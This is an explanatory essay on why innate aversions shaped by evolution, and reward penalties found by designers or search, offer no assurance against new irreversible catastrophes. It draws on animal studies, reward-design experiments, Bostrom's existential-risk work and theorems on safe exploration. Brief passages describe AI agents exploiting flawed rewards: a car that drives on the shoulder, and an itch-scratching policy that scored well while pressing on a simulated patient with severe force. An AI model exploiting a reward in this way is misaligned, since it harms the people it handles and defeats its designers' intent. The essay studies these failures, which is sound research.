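# Why evolved or designed danger priors cannot anticipate novel catastrophes

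## How innate aversions arise and what the argument claims

A danger prior is a disposition to avoid certain dangers that an agent has before any harmful experience of its own. Many animals have such priors. Newly hatched chicks, for example, flee or freeze at signs of a threat without having learned to (Queen Mary University of London, *Chicks born with ability to distinguish and avoid different dangers*). Engineers can give artificial agents similar dispositions by writing penalties by hand or by running a program that searches through many candidate penalties and keeps the ones that work.

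A danger prior spreads through evolution, or an engineer keeps it, because candidates that had it did better in some set of situations than candidates that lacked it. From this, the argument concludes that neither process gives any assurance against a new kind of catastrophe, meaning a harm that nobody can undo and from which the agent, or its whole lineage, does not recover. How far this conclusion reaches depends on terms that are less clear than they sound, especially "new".

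### Why some lessons have to be inborn

Animals could in principle learn most avoidance from experience, but they cannot learn from an encounter that kills them. Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019), in *Social learning through associative processes*, compare a young fox, which can fail to catch prey many times and still improve, with a young rabbit, which has to flee properly the first time. They therefore expect genes to contribute more to recognising predators than to recognising food.

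Deaths can change a population's innate aversions even though the animals that die learn nothing from them. Rabbits that failed to run from danger left fewer young, so today's rabbits descend mostly from the ones that ran and are born with an aversion to it.

Innate aversions can be quite specific. In *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025) tested laboratory-born deer mice of two sister species, one from densely overgrown prairie and the other from open fields. They showed the mice an expanding shape overhead, roughly what a diving bird of prey looks like from below. At an intermediate contrast, 24 of 25 prairie mice ran, compared with 6 of 28 open-field mice, which tended to freeze. The open-field species needed about twice the threat intensity before it switched from freezing to running. This difference is consistent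 with an effect of habitat, but a comparison among a few species cannot establish that habitat caused it.

The arena contained only a moving shape, not a hawk. An aversion attaches to a cue, a perceptible feature such as a shape, a sound or a drop in height that stands in for the danger. A rising ultrasonic tone produced much the same split between the species. Of the prairie mice, 12 of 24 escaped from it, compared with 1 of 19 open-field mice.

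Animals can also learn from each other's alarm. In a simulation by Lind and colleagues, a young animal is born with a strong aversion to its species' warning call but none to a predator. If it ignores the predator and then hears the call, it becomes averse to the predator too, and it learns to escape much sooner than an animal that has to wait for an attack. The simulated animals survive their attacks, which makes learning alone look more effective than it would be if attacks could kill. Learning from alarm still depends on the inborn aversion to the call and on an older animal that already knows the predator, so it can't protect against a danger that no animal has met and survived.

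The psychologist Robert Bolles thought that even fast learning about danger depended more on inheritance than it seemed to. According to *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine and defence, he argued that an animal learns an avoidance response quickly when the response matches something it already does innately.

### Reward and the two loops

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, an agent acts, its situation changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Over time it learns to act in ways that collect more total reward. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function. Its counterpart in animals is primary reward, which covers things like food and pain that animals seek or avoid without having to learn to. Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward tends to follow from each situation, so that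 a place where food usually turns up becomes attractive in its own right. In these terms, an innate aversion is a penalty in the reward function, and a learned one is a low estimate in the value function.

Two processes shape an agent, one nested inside the other. The inner loop is the learning an agent does during its lifetime or training run. The outer loop is the slow process that shapes what the agent starts with. In animals this is natural selection, and in artificial agents it is an automated search or a developer's revisions. The selection environment consists of the situations in which the outer loop compares its candidates and how often each situation occurs.

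Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this picture into a definition. The optimal reward function is the one that maximises expected fitness over a distribution of environments. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later wrote it in symbols:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

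The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The history $h$ is one lifetime of agent $A$, learning in environment $E$ with reward function $r_A$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that lifetime as a single number. The inner expectation averages fitness over the chance variation between lifetimes in one environment. The outer expectation averages over environments drawn from the set $\mathcal{E}$ with probabilities $P$. The arg max then selects the reward function with the highest average fitness from $R_A$, the space of reward functions available to the agent.

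Fitness and reward are separate, and the agent pursues only reward, so a good reward function may well penalise something that does not itself reduce fitness. A hazard can affect the choice of reward function only if some environment with non-zero probability contains it and $F$ reflects the damage. The space $R_A$ also limits the choice, because a reward function can respond only to features that the agent's own machinery represents.

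### An aversion to thirst

Singh and colleagues built a very small world in which an aversion emerged. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four rooms with gaps between them. Food is in one corner and water in another, which makes twelve possible layouts, and the layout stays fixed for the agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at every step.

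They then tried 3,240 reward functions. Each function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each function, they sampled layouts, let an agent learn from scratch in each one, and averaged the agents' fitness.

The best reward function penalised thirst, and it outperformed the obvious choice of rewarding the agent for being fed and ignoring thirst. It gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The difference of 0.04 is in effect a penalty for thirst, and average fitness peaked at a penalty of that size. The same function gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty and only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, which looks odd, but agents spend so little time fed that Singh and colleagues left those states out of the comparison. Every reward function that beat the best thirst-blind one penalised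 thirst, and only penalties within a narrow range achieved this. Some functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time but scored badly, because they rewarded avoiding thirst so strongly that the agents seldom ate.

The fitness score did not include thirst, but the search still produced a penalty for it because thirst blocked eating in all twelve layouts. The position of the water varied between layouts, so each agent learned its own route between the two corners during the inner loop.

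The simulation is an incomplete model of fear because thirst in it never kills. An agent with unlimited time would probably have learned to drink without any penalty, but the penalty speeds up learning within a finite life. The case for an inborn penalty is even stronger with a lethal hazard, because the inner loop cannot learn from an encounter that kills the agent. The outer loop still finds the penalty in the same way, by averaging over many lives, some of which went badly.

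### Designers in place of natural selection

The world of food and water is small, but designing rewards for it is not trivial. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses as its test bed a modified version in which earlier work had found that practitioners struggled to write good rewards by hand.

In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) replaces the evolution of Singh and colleagues' account with a designer, who looks for the reward function that best serves the designer's goals when an agent pursues it. Sorg assumes a single environment instead of a distribution, but the two set-ups are equivalent because a distribution can be treated as one environment that starts with a random draw. In one of Sorg's examples, a designer punishes a self-driving car for crashing and rewards it for arriving. The car may then drive on the shoulder, because the reward function doesn't penalize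 doing so.

A reward function can fit the conditions it was selected under very closely. Sorg built a grid world with worms, worth 0.04 each, and fish, worth 1.0 each, where catching a fish means carrying a worm across the grid without eating it. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward function produces agents that live on worms. At 26,000 steps, with nothing else about the world changed, it produces agents that fish. Later experiments, including one in Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), test a reward function found by search on something the search never included.

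Language models now often do the designer's job. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that repeatedly propose a reward, train an agent on it, evaluate the behaviour and revise the reward. One policy from such a loop, trained to scratch a simulated patient's itch, scored well on the task's standard reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Excessive force is a familiar danger for a robot that touches people, but the standard reward gave it too little weight to prevent a good score. In the terms of the definition, the problem was in $F$, not $P$.

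### New, rare and irreversible hazards

A hazard is novel if it was absent from the selection environment. Novelty is relative to the outer loop, so an individual's first encounter with something does not make it novel. A second small world from Singh and colleagues illustrates this. Food sits in boxes, and in one version the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Of the 54,000 reward functions they tried, the best made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant to a hungry agent than the alternatives (−0.01 against −0.05). Agents therefore practised opening boxes from the start and were ready when the food arrived. Each agent was seeing food in a box for the first time, but food had appeared in every life that the search scored. A young rabbit meeting its first fox is in the same position, because foxes were part of the environment in which its ancestors were selected.

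Rare hazards do occur in the selection environment, and they count towards the average score in proportion to their frequency and damage. An outer loop that samples enough environments can therefore produce an aversion to them, but it may not sample enough. Suppose a hazard occurs in one environment in a thousand and the search scores each candidate on 200 sampled environments, the number over which Singh and colleagues averaged. The chance that a candidate's sample contains no instance of the hazard is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. In those samples, a rare hazard is indistinguishable from an absent one, but more sampling solves the problem only if the hazard is rare.

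Inborn aversion works best against familiar, irreversible hazards such as cliffs. A fatal fall ends one animal's learning, but others survive and reproduce. Selection cannot produce an aversion to an event that kills a whole lineage, because no descendants remain in which the aversion could appear, even if the event has happened to many other lineages. The argument applies most strongly to hazards that are both new and irreversible. If a new hazard causes only recoverable harm, the inner loop of individual learning can deal with it.

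### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the claim is that an outer loop installs no aversion to any novel hazard. The weak form is that an outer loop doesn't guarantee such an aversion, because whether an agent avoids a novel hazard depends on whether the hazard shares cues with something in the selection environment.

A single clear counterexample would refute the strong form, and the deer mice are already evidence against it. Their ancestors never met a laboratory's artificial shadow, yet the mice ran from it. Presumably they would also run from a diving drone, which could hurt them. A defender might reply that looming is an old danger in a new form. But that restricts the strong form to hazards that share no cue with any old one, and the restricted version is hard to distinguish from the weak form. Some biologists already work with something like the weak form. Carthey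 and Blumstein (2018) use prey's "eco-evolutionary experience" to predict how they will respond to particular predators, including recently introduced ones. This makes sense only if exposure to old predators carries over to some new ones but not others.

The weak form has a different problem. It is uninformative on its own, because hardly anything in biology or engineering is guaranteed. To be informative, it needs some estimate of how often cues carry over and for which hazards. The evidence from theory, people, animals and artificial agents has to supply that estimate, and it will also be the test of which form, if either, to believe.

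The argument's force depends a good deal on broad danger priors, which are forms of caution that respond to a general property, such as unfamiliarity or irreversibility, rather than to a particular hazard. Neophobia, or wariness of the unfamiliar, is the clearest example. Novel hazards will usually look unfamiliar, so a strong and reliable neophobia would cover most of them and leave even the weak form of the argument with little practical force. But selection can also favour seeking novelty. Singh and colleagues built a third simulated world in which a worm sits out of sight at the end of one of three corridors, and a new one appears elsewhere after each meal. Reward could depend on eating and on how long ago the agent had last taken the same action in the same place. The best reward function put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing what the agent had not done recently. Agents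 with that function ate about 409 worms in a lifetime, while agents rewarded for eating alone ate about one. Nothing in the corridors could hurt the agents, but in a world with hidden pits, the same reward function would send them towards squares they had not tried.

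## The selection argument worked through

The search that produced the novelty-seeking reward function tested agents only in corridors without pits. If a second version of the function added a heavy penalty for stepping towards a pit, the penalty would never apply in those corridors. Agents with either version would get the same rewards at every step, learn the same behaviour and eat the same number of worms. A search that ranks reward functions by score would therefore have no basis for ranking the version with the penalty higher.

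### Why the scores tie

The same holds for any absent hazard. Let $H$ be the set of all situations that an agent could get into in environments with non-zero probability. If two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ agree throughout $H$, the agent learns and acts in the same way with either one, and the expected fitness in the definition of the optimal reward function comes out equal:

$$r_1(x) = r_2(x)\ \text{for every}\ x \in H \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[F \mid r_1] = \mathbb{E}[F \mid r_2]$$

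Either both functions are optimal or neither is, whatever rewards they assign outside $H$. The proof's one condition is that the agent applies its reward function only to situations it encounters. An agent that plans by imagining outcomes and scoring them might take detours around places where it suspects a pit. Its score would then differ, but in a world without pits the detours would mostly reduce the number of worms it gets.

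When candidates tie, something other than the score decides how the winning agent behaves near pits, so it may still be cautious. Suppose the selection environment contains drops of up to ten metres. One candidate penalises every drop deeper than one metre, and another penalises only drops between one and ten metres. They tie, but only the first keeps an agent back from the edge of a hundred-metre cliff. Which one the search returns may depend on its bias. For example, if engineers let it combine only a few simple terms, it may be unable to express the ten-metre cap. The result may also depend on chance, such as which candidate the search happened to try first. If the agent's sensors register an edge but not its depth, the two penalties produce the same behaviour, because every drop presents the same cue.

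There was already a near tie in the world of food and water, where the best reward function had odd values for states in which agents spent hardly any time. Something similar happens in bacteria. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) discusses an experiment in which populations of *E. coli* have lived for more than 50,000 generations with glucose as their only source of carbon and energy. Early in the experiment, most changes in how the bacteria coped with other conditions were side effects of adapting to this one, and the bacteria grew better in some conditions they never met and worse in others.

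### When an aversion pays for itself

So far the extra penalty has been free. Real aversions cost something, such as food left uneaten or time spent hiding. Let $p$ be the chance that an animal meets a hazard during its life, $L$ the share of its expected fitness that the encounter takes away, and $c$ the share that the aversion costs whether or not the hazard appears. If the aversion always prevents the loss, it spreads when

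$$pL > c$$

If $p = 0.01$, $L = 0.5$ and $c = 0.001$, the aversion prevents an average fitness loss of 0.005 and itself reduces fitness by 0.001. The net advantage is 0.004, so the aversion spreads. The two effects would cancel out if only one animal in 500 met the hazard. For a novel hazard, $p = 0$, so the aversion prevents no loss but still reduces fitness, and selection removes it.

These calculations ignore random drift, the change in how common a trait is that results from accidents of survival and reproduction in a finite population. As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs any fitness difference smaller than about $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals. With $N = 10{,}000$ the threshold is 0.00005, and the aversion's net advantage of 0.004 is far above it, so selection can favor the aversion reliably. With $N = 100$ the threshold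 is 0.005, so a small population could lose the useful aversion, or end up with a useless one, by accident. Even in a large population, a single new mutation with an advantage of 0.004 has only about a 0.8% chance of spreading, because chance usually eliminates it in the first few generations.

Drift and mutation also erode aversions to hazards that no longer exist. *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007) calculates how long a population keeps an unused response. Population size makes surprisingly little difference. The main term is $1/(m + s/2)$, where $m$ is the rate at which mutations disable the response and $s$ is how much the response reduces fitness. If $s$ is 0.001 and mutations are very rare, this term is about 2,000 generations. If the response does not reduce fitness and mutations disable it once in 100,000 births, the term is 100,000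 generations. A population can therefore keep an aversion that barely reduces fitness for a very long time after the danger has disappeared, and if the danger returns, the aversion may look like foresight.

In *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*, Visser, Alborn and colleagues (2021) simulated how often a population must use an ability to keep it, though the ability they studied is unrelated to fear. The wasps grow inside other insects, and some make their own fat only when the host is lean. Each of the 10,000 simulated individuals started with a small gene network that correctly switched fat production on and off, and the population was then given only fat hosts. When lean hosts never returned, the networks' accuracy fell to 50%, the same as a random network's. When variable hosts returned every 100 generations on average, accuracy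 fell at first but recovered to over 90% after about 100,000 generations. With one return per 1,000 generations, it recovered to over 75%. The networks also became harder for mutations to damage.

The simulated mutation rate, 0.001 per gene, is much higher than is typical in animals, so real decay would usually be slower. The exact figures matter less here than the difference between rare use and no use. A population can keep a defence even if very few of its members ever need it, but the argument is about hazards that no member has ever needed a defence against.

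### Hazards that a designer's sample misses

A designer who searches over rewards faces the sampling problem in a harsher form than in the earlier example of 200 environments. Suppose a hazard occurs in one environment in 100,000 and the designer tests every candidate on 10,000. The chance that the sample contains no instance is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

About nine times in ten, the designer does not see the hazard. The designer would need roughly 300,000 environments for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

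Even if the search encounters the hazard, it may not keep a penalty that avoids it. Suppose an agent scores about 1 in an ordinary environment and 0 if the hazard strikes, and a penalty would prevent that loss but lower the score by 0.001 in every environment. If the hazard appears in one of 10,000 environments, the penalty adds only 0.0001 to the average score while subtracting 0.001, so the search rejects it. If the search draws fresh environments for each candidate, noise would probably hide the benefit anyway, because with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the scores, the average over 10,000 environments has a standard error of 0.001, ten times the benefit.

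At the hazard's true frequency, the penalty is worthwhile only if the designer counts one disaster as worse than losing 100 lifetimes of ordinary score. That weight may well be right for a harm that spreads beyond the agent, but somebody has to write it into $F$. A designer who already suspects a particular hazard can also put it into every tenth environment and correct for its true frequency afterwards. Neither remedy helps with a hazard the designer hasn't thought of.

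### Disasters that strike everyone at once

The rule $pL > c$ assumes that individuals run into the hazard one at a time. The calculation is different when a flood or a freeze hits a whole population in the same generation.

Take a trait that costs its carriers 1% of their fitness in every generation but spares them a disaster that kills 99.9% of everyone else. In each ordinary generation the ratio of carriers to non-carriers shrinks by a factor of 0.99. A disaster multiplies it by 1,000. If one strikes every $T$ generations, the ratio changes over a full cycle by a factor of

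$$1000 \times 0.99^{T}$$

For $T = 500$ the factor is about 6.6, so carriers become more common each cycle and the population keeps the trait. For $T = 1{,}000$ it is about 0.043, so carriers fall to less than a twentieth of their former share each cycle and the trait disappears. The break-even interval is about 687 generations.

Under the simple rule, if the same 99.9% risk of death fell on individuals separately, selection would favour the trait only if each of them faced it about once in 100 generations. Shared disasters favour protection more strongly because reproductive success multiplies across generations. Non-carriers may outreproduce carriers for 500 generations, but one event then kills nearly all of them at once. *Courting disaster* (Ratcliff, Hawthorne and Libby, 2014) reports a compatible result for organisms that spread their risk by producing varied offspring. Rapid diversification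 does best when a single disaster affects a large fraction of the population, especially in small populations that disasters hit often.

This makes natural selection somewhat better than a designer's search at retaining protection against rare collective disasters. The definition of the optimal reward function averages fitness over lifetimes, so it follows the simple rule. If a disaster struck once every 500 generations, an engineer who scored the trait this way would drop it, while natural selection would keep it.

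A finite population can lose the trait entirely, though. If a population held at 10,000 starts with equal numbers of carriers and non-carriers, about 65 carriers remain, on average, after 500 quiet generations. After 1,000, the expected number is less than one, so there will often be no carriers left when the disaster comes. Irregular timing adds to the risk, because a single long gap can eliminate a trait that selection would favor if disasters came at the average interval.

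*The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* (2007) gives approximate conditions for a finite population to evolve such insurance. In the model, evolution favours it by a ratio of at least $R$ only if $sN > \log R$ and $\theta N > \sqrt{R}$, where $N$ is the population size, $s$ is the advantage in the rare conditions and $\theta$ is the rate at which they occur. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $R = 10$, the rare conditions must occur at least once in about 3,200 generations. A larger population can evolve insurance against rarer events, but no population size is enough if $\theta$ is zero.

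In *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable*, simulated animals could evolve to nest at different heights, while the frequency of floods and the share of the population they reached varied between runs. Populations ended up nesting either on the ground or just above flood level, and runs with the same settings rarely differed. Some populations went extinct. Ground nesting is better when there is no flood, so a population well adapted to the usual conditions can be unprotected when one comes.

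### The first disaster and the last one

All these calculations assume that the disaster has struck before. The first time it strikes, selection can act only on variation that already exists.

Suppose mutations produce the protective trait in one birth in a million. Because the trait lowers fitness by 1%, selection holds it at a frequency of about $0.000001/0.01$, or one individual in 10,000. A population of a million contains about 100 carriers when the first disaster arrives. They survive along with about 1,000 lucky non-carriers, so the trait jumps from 0.01% of the population to about 9%. A population of 10,000 would have had only one carrier on average, and quite possibly none. In both cases the number of carriers beforehand depends on the mutation rate and the loss of fitness, and the coming disaster has no influence on it. If no second disaster follows soon enough, the trait becomes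 rare again.

Natural selection can therefore strengthen a danger prior after a first disaster only through survivors. If the disaster kills everyone, including those who carry the prior, no one is left to pass it on. The question of whether any carriers survive also applies to whole groups of species in the mass extinctions in the fossil record.

Disasters that an animal can cause by its own actions pose a further difficulty. If any one member of a population can set off an event that kills all of them, an individual that refrains is worse off for it, while its neighbours survive equally well thanks to its restraint. If a neighbour sets off the disaster, careful and careless individuals all die. Selection within the population therefore works against restraint until the disaster happens. Across many separate populations, the careless ones might die out, leaving the careful ones, but this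 again only sorts populations by traits they already have. It also requires many populations to lose, so a species that lives as a single connected population can't rely on it.

### Ancestral environments and existential risks

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides make the biological half of this argument in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). An animal's genes are fixed at conception, before the conditions it will face are known, so Tooby and Cosmides conclude that present conditions play no part in explaining how animals are built. When behaviour suits the present, it does so because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways that matter to the mechanism producing that behaviour.

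They call the relevant past the environment of evolutionary adaptedness. They define it as a statistical composite of ancestral conditions, "not a place or a habitat, or even a time period". Each property is weighted by how often it occurred and how much it affected fitness, which corresponds to the product $pL$. The composite differs from one adaptation to the next, for example between the human eye and language, so a hazard can be old for one part of an animal and new for another.

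Tooby and Cosmides's main example is an aversion that misfires. People who grow up in close contact during their first years tend to feel little sexual interest in each other as adults. Among human ancestors, children raised together were usually relatives, so the aversion reduced inbreeding. In Israeli kibbutzim, small groups of unrelated children grew up together from infancy, and they too lacked sexual interest in one another, even though they weren't at risk of inbreeding. Tooby and Cosmides call this an environmental "mutation", meaning a change in a feature of the world that had been stable for generations. They argue that a single such change can make many adaptations malfunction.

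The case supports the weak form of the claim better than the strong one. The mechanism responded in an orderly way to a situation that hadn't existed before, by treating playmates as siblings. Tooby and Cosmides say that adaptations depend on resemblance to the past, but not that new situations always lack that resemblance.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom made the corresponding argument about humanity. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. He argues that humans have evolved no mechanisms for managing such risks, "either biologically or culturally". Including culture widens the outer loop, because laws, safety rules and social attitudes change after disasters much as a gene pool does, though faster. Bostrom's examples of dangers that shaped our responses to risk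 include dangerous animals, poisonous foods, Chernobyl and AIDS. Enough people survived each of these to revise their habits.

Bostrom argues that we cannot deal with existential disasters in the usual way, by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, because there is no second attempt. He says this approach has to be replaced by foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention in advance. He also points out that reducing existential risk is a global public good, so markets may supply too little of it.

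People may still learn something useful by trial and error if a terminal danger has smaller, survivable versions. Influenza and smallpox are on Bostrom's list of familiar hazards, and some of what people learned from them, such as isolating the sick, would presumably help against a far worse disease. This is consistent with Bostrom's claim, which is only that we can't "necessarily" rely on old institutions and norms. The argument is strongest for dangers that have no survivable smaller version.

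A related worry is that people can't find an extinction of all life in their own past, because they wouldn't exist if one had happened. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed this blind spot under the name "anthropic shadow", and several writers have inferred from it that survivors see too few past disasters and so underestimate the risk. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that such histories are unobservable but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record. One possible reason is that a high rate of total disasters would make it unlikely for anyone to have survived this long, so survival is evidence of a lower rate. Whoever is right about what people can infer from the past, an accurate estimate of old risks would not give them an aversion to a new one.

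### New hazards with old cues

The indifference argument requires the new hazard to lie outside $H$, and whether it does depends on what the agent can perceive. If a new hazard presents the same cue as an old one, the agent responds the same way, as the deer mice did to the artificial shadow.

Such coverage is real but coincidental, since the outer loop did not select for it. Shared cues can also attract animals to a new hazard. A new poison that tastes sweet shares its cue with ripe fruit, so animals selected to eat fruit will drink it. Predicting caution therefore requires knowing not only that cues carry over, but also which cues the new hazard has and what they used to indicate.

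*How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues, 2019) complicates the argument further. It considers environments that change more slowly than the animals reproduce, so that no individual lives through a change. Selection compares individuals only within a generation, so it does not directly favour flexibility. Flexibility can still evolve as a by-product of inefficient short-term selection, even without competition between lineages. An outer loop can thus produce a useful general ability that it never directly rewarded. However, these environments vary over the population's history, so the result concerns readiness for kinds of change that have happened before. It makes broad danger priors more plausible but does not show that they would respond to an entirely new hazard.

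### Calculating a danger nobody has met

Someone who reasons about a danger doesn't have to wait for candidates to succeed or fail. In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley on the planned atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy from this fusion might then heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. No selection environment had ever contained such a hazard, and even one occurrence would have been catastrophic.

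*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that a chain reaction in the atmosphere was very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, an expert on how hot gases lose energy as radiation, and the two concluded that confirming the atmosphere's safety would take further experiments. The first nuclear test went ahead in July 1945 on the strength of theory, before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

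Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin worked out the argument in detail a year later. Nuclear burning can spread through air only if newly heated air gains more energy from fusion than it loses, so they calculated both rates at a range of temperatures. They estimated the chance of fusion from the size of the nucleus and assumed that each reaction released a generous amount of energy. They then calculated how fast the air would lose energy as hot electrons gave off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It stayed above one throughout but shrank as the temperature rose. *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes their finding that it fell to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. The three physicists called this "disquieting", though they thought that only bombs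 far larger than those then under consideration could produce such heat.

Later evidence was reassuring. In the 1950s, experimenters at Oak Ridge measured nitrogen fusion with an accelerator built for the purpose, and Wiescher and Langanke report that it was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Explosions also heat the air to only a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times lower than the temperature at which the safety margin became thin. In 1961 the Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first test, without igniting the atmosphere.

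This is a fairly clear exception to the idea that protection has to come from past encounters, though it's less clear that reasoning escapes the past altogether. Teller's method for calculating fusion rates came from his 1938 work with George Gamow on how stars burn, so he was applying existing physics to a new danger. Foresight, like inborn caution, seems to need some overlap with earlier experience, but the overlap can be in an underlying mechanism rather than in something an animal could see or hear. Tooby and Cosmides go further and argue that even the mental machinery for planning sorts new situations into categories shaped by ancestral conditions. That could well affect which dangers people think of checking, though it didn't stop them from checking this one.

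A designer can build the result of such a calculation into an artificial agent by writing a penalty by hand, or by adding an environment with the hazard to those the search samples. The set $H$ then includes the hazard, and reward functions that ignore it no longer tie with those that don't. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to blind search than to a designer who thinks ahead.

But the designer's calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Writing $X$ for the disaster and $A$ for the event that the argument is sound, the full probability is

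$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the calculation is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The risk from a flaw is then one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk, so refining the one-in-a-billion figure would hardly change the total. The flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues use the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. The physicists of 1946 made some allowance for such flaws by choosing pessimistic assumptions, and they conceded that a more complex form of burning might still sustain itself.

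They also overlooked a reaction that was certain to happen. The explosions released enormous numbers of neutrons, which turned nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, Wiescher and Langanke note, the tests had doubled its relative concentration in the atmosphere. This did not threaten the planet's survival, but the analysis had missed it while concentrating on another way for nitrogen to react. Bostrom lists "something unforeseen" among the ways intelligent life on Earth might end, because he thinks it would be foolish to assume that anyone has already thought of all the serious risks. Nobody can calculate a safety factor for an unforeseen risk or add it to a training environment.

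## Theorems about acting where one mistake is final

If neither selection nor a designer has prepared an agent for a danger, the agent might still learn to avoid it during its own lifetime. A problem with two actions shows why this can fail. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has tried neither and can't observe any difference between them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent that picks at random ends up in Hell half the time. No rule can guarantee better odds, because a rule that picks the good action will pick the bad one if the two are swapped.

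Learning doesn't help here because the agent can find out what an irreversible step does only by taking it. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that mistakes don't last, for example because the agent returns to the start after each attempt. Another way to avoid it is to judge an agent only by how well it does from its current state. By that standard, an agent stuck where all its options are equally bad is doing perfectly well, even if its own mistake put it there.

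### Agents that have to try everything

An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best still achievable from its position. It may make any number of mistakes along the way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or end up incapacitated.

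The proof starts from an agent that gives up on some course of action after nine attempts. A computer could simulate an environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth attempt. In that environment the agent would never receive that reward, which contradicts the guarantee. So it has to make a tenth attempt, and by the same reasoning an eleventh, and so on without end. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and further attempts bring it closer to zero.

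The agent escapes destruction only if it permanently loses the ability to bring it about. Cohen and colleagues count this as incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer harm itself can't do much else either. They also assume that the true environment never offers permanent near-maximal reward, since an agent that had found it could stop exploring. The asymptotically optimal agents that researchers had designed by the time of the paper try everything even without this assumption.

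One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An agent that weighs probabilities can likewise stop exploring without ruling out a better option. In an example from the paper, a reliable action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 per step after that. The agent initially assigns a 50% chance to that step never coming. Trying the second action is worthwhile at the start, because a plan that tries it once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the reliable action. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the second action will never give a reward. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying.

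Such an agent gives up the guarantee that it will eventually act optimally in exchange for a chance of survival. Whether it stops before a fatal attempt depends on the probabilities it started with. These have to come from the outer loop, so individual learning doesn't supply what selection failed to provide.

### Commit or abstain

Most new situations resemble old ones to some degree, and an agent can sometimes hold back. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) models both. In each round the agent observes a situation $x$, a point in $n$-dimensional space whose origin represents a completely familiar situation. The agent then either commits, which means following a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower bound, and the agent can learn it only by committing.

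Two assumptions connect the unfamiliar to the familiar. Committing pays more than 0 at the origin, and its payoff $r$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Suppose that $L = 2$, that the payoff from committing is 1 at the origin, and that the agent now faces a situation at distance 10. The payoff there might still be 1, or it might have fallen at the maximum rate to $1 - 2 \times 10 = -19$. The agent's evidence is the same in both cases.

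Liaw and Plaut measure success by regret, the total gap between what the agent earns and what it would have earned by choosing correctly in every round. An agent is learning if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average gap per round shrinks to zero.

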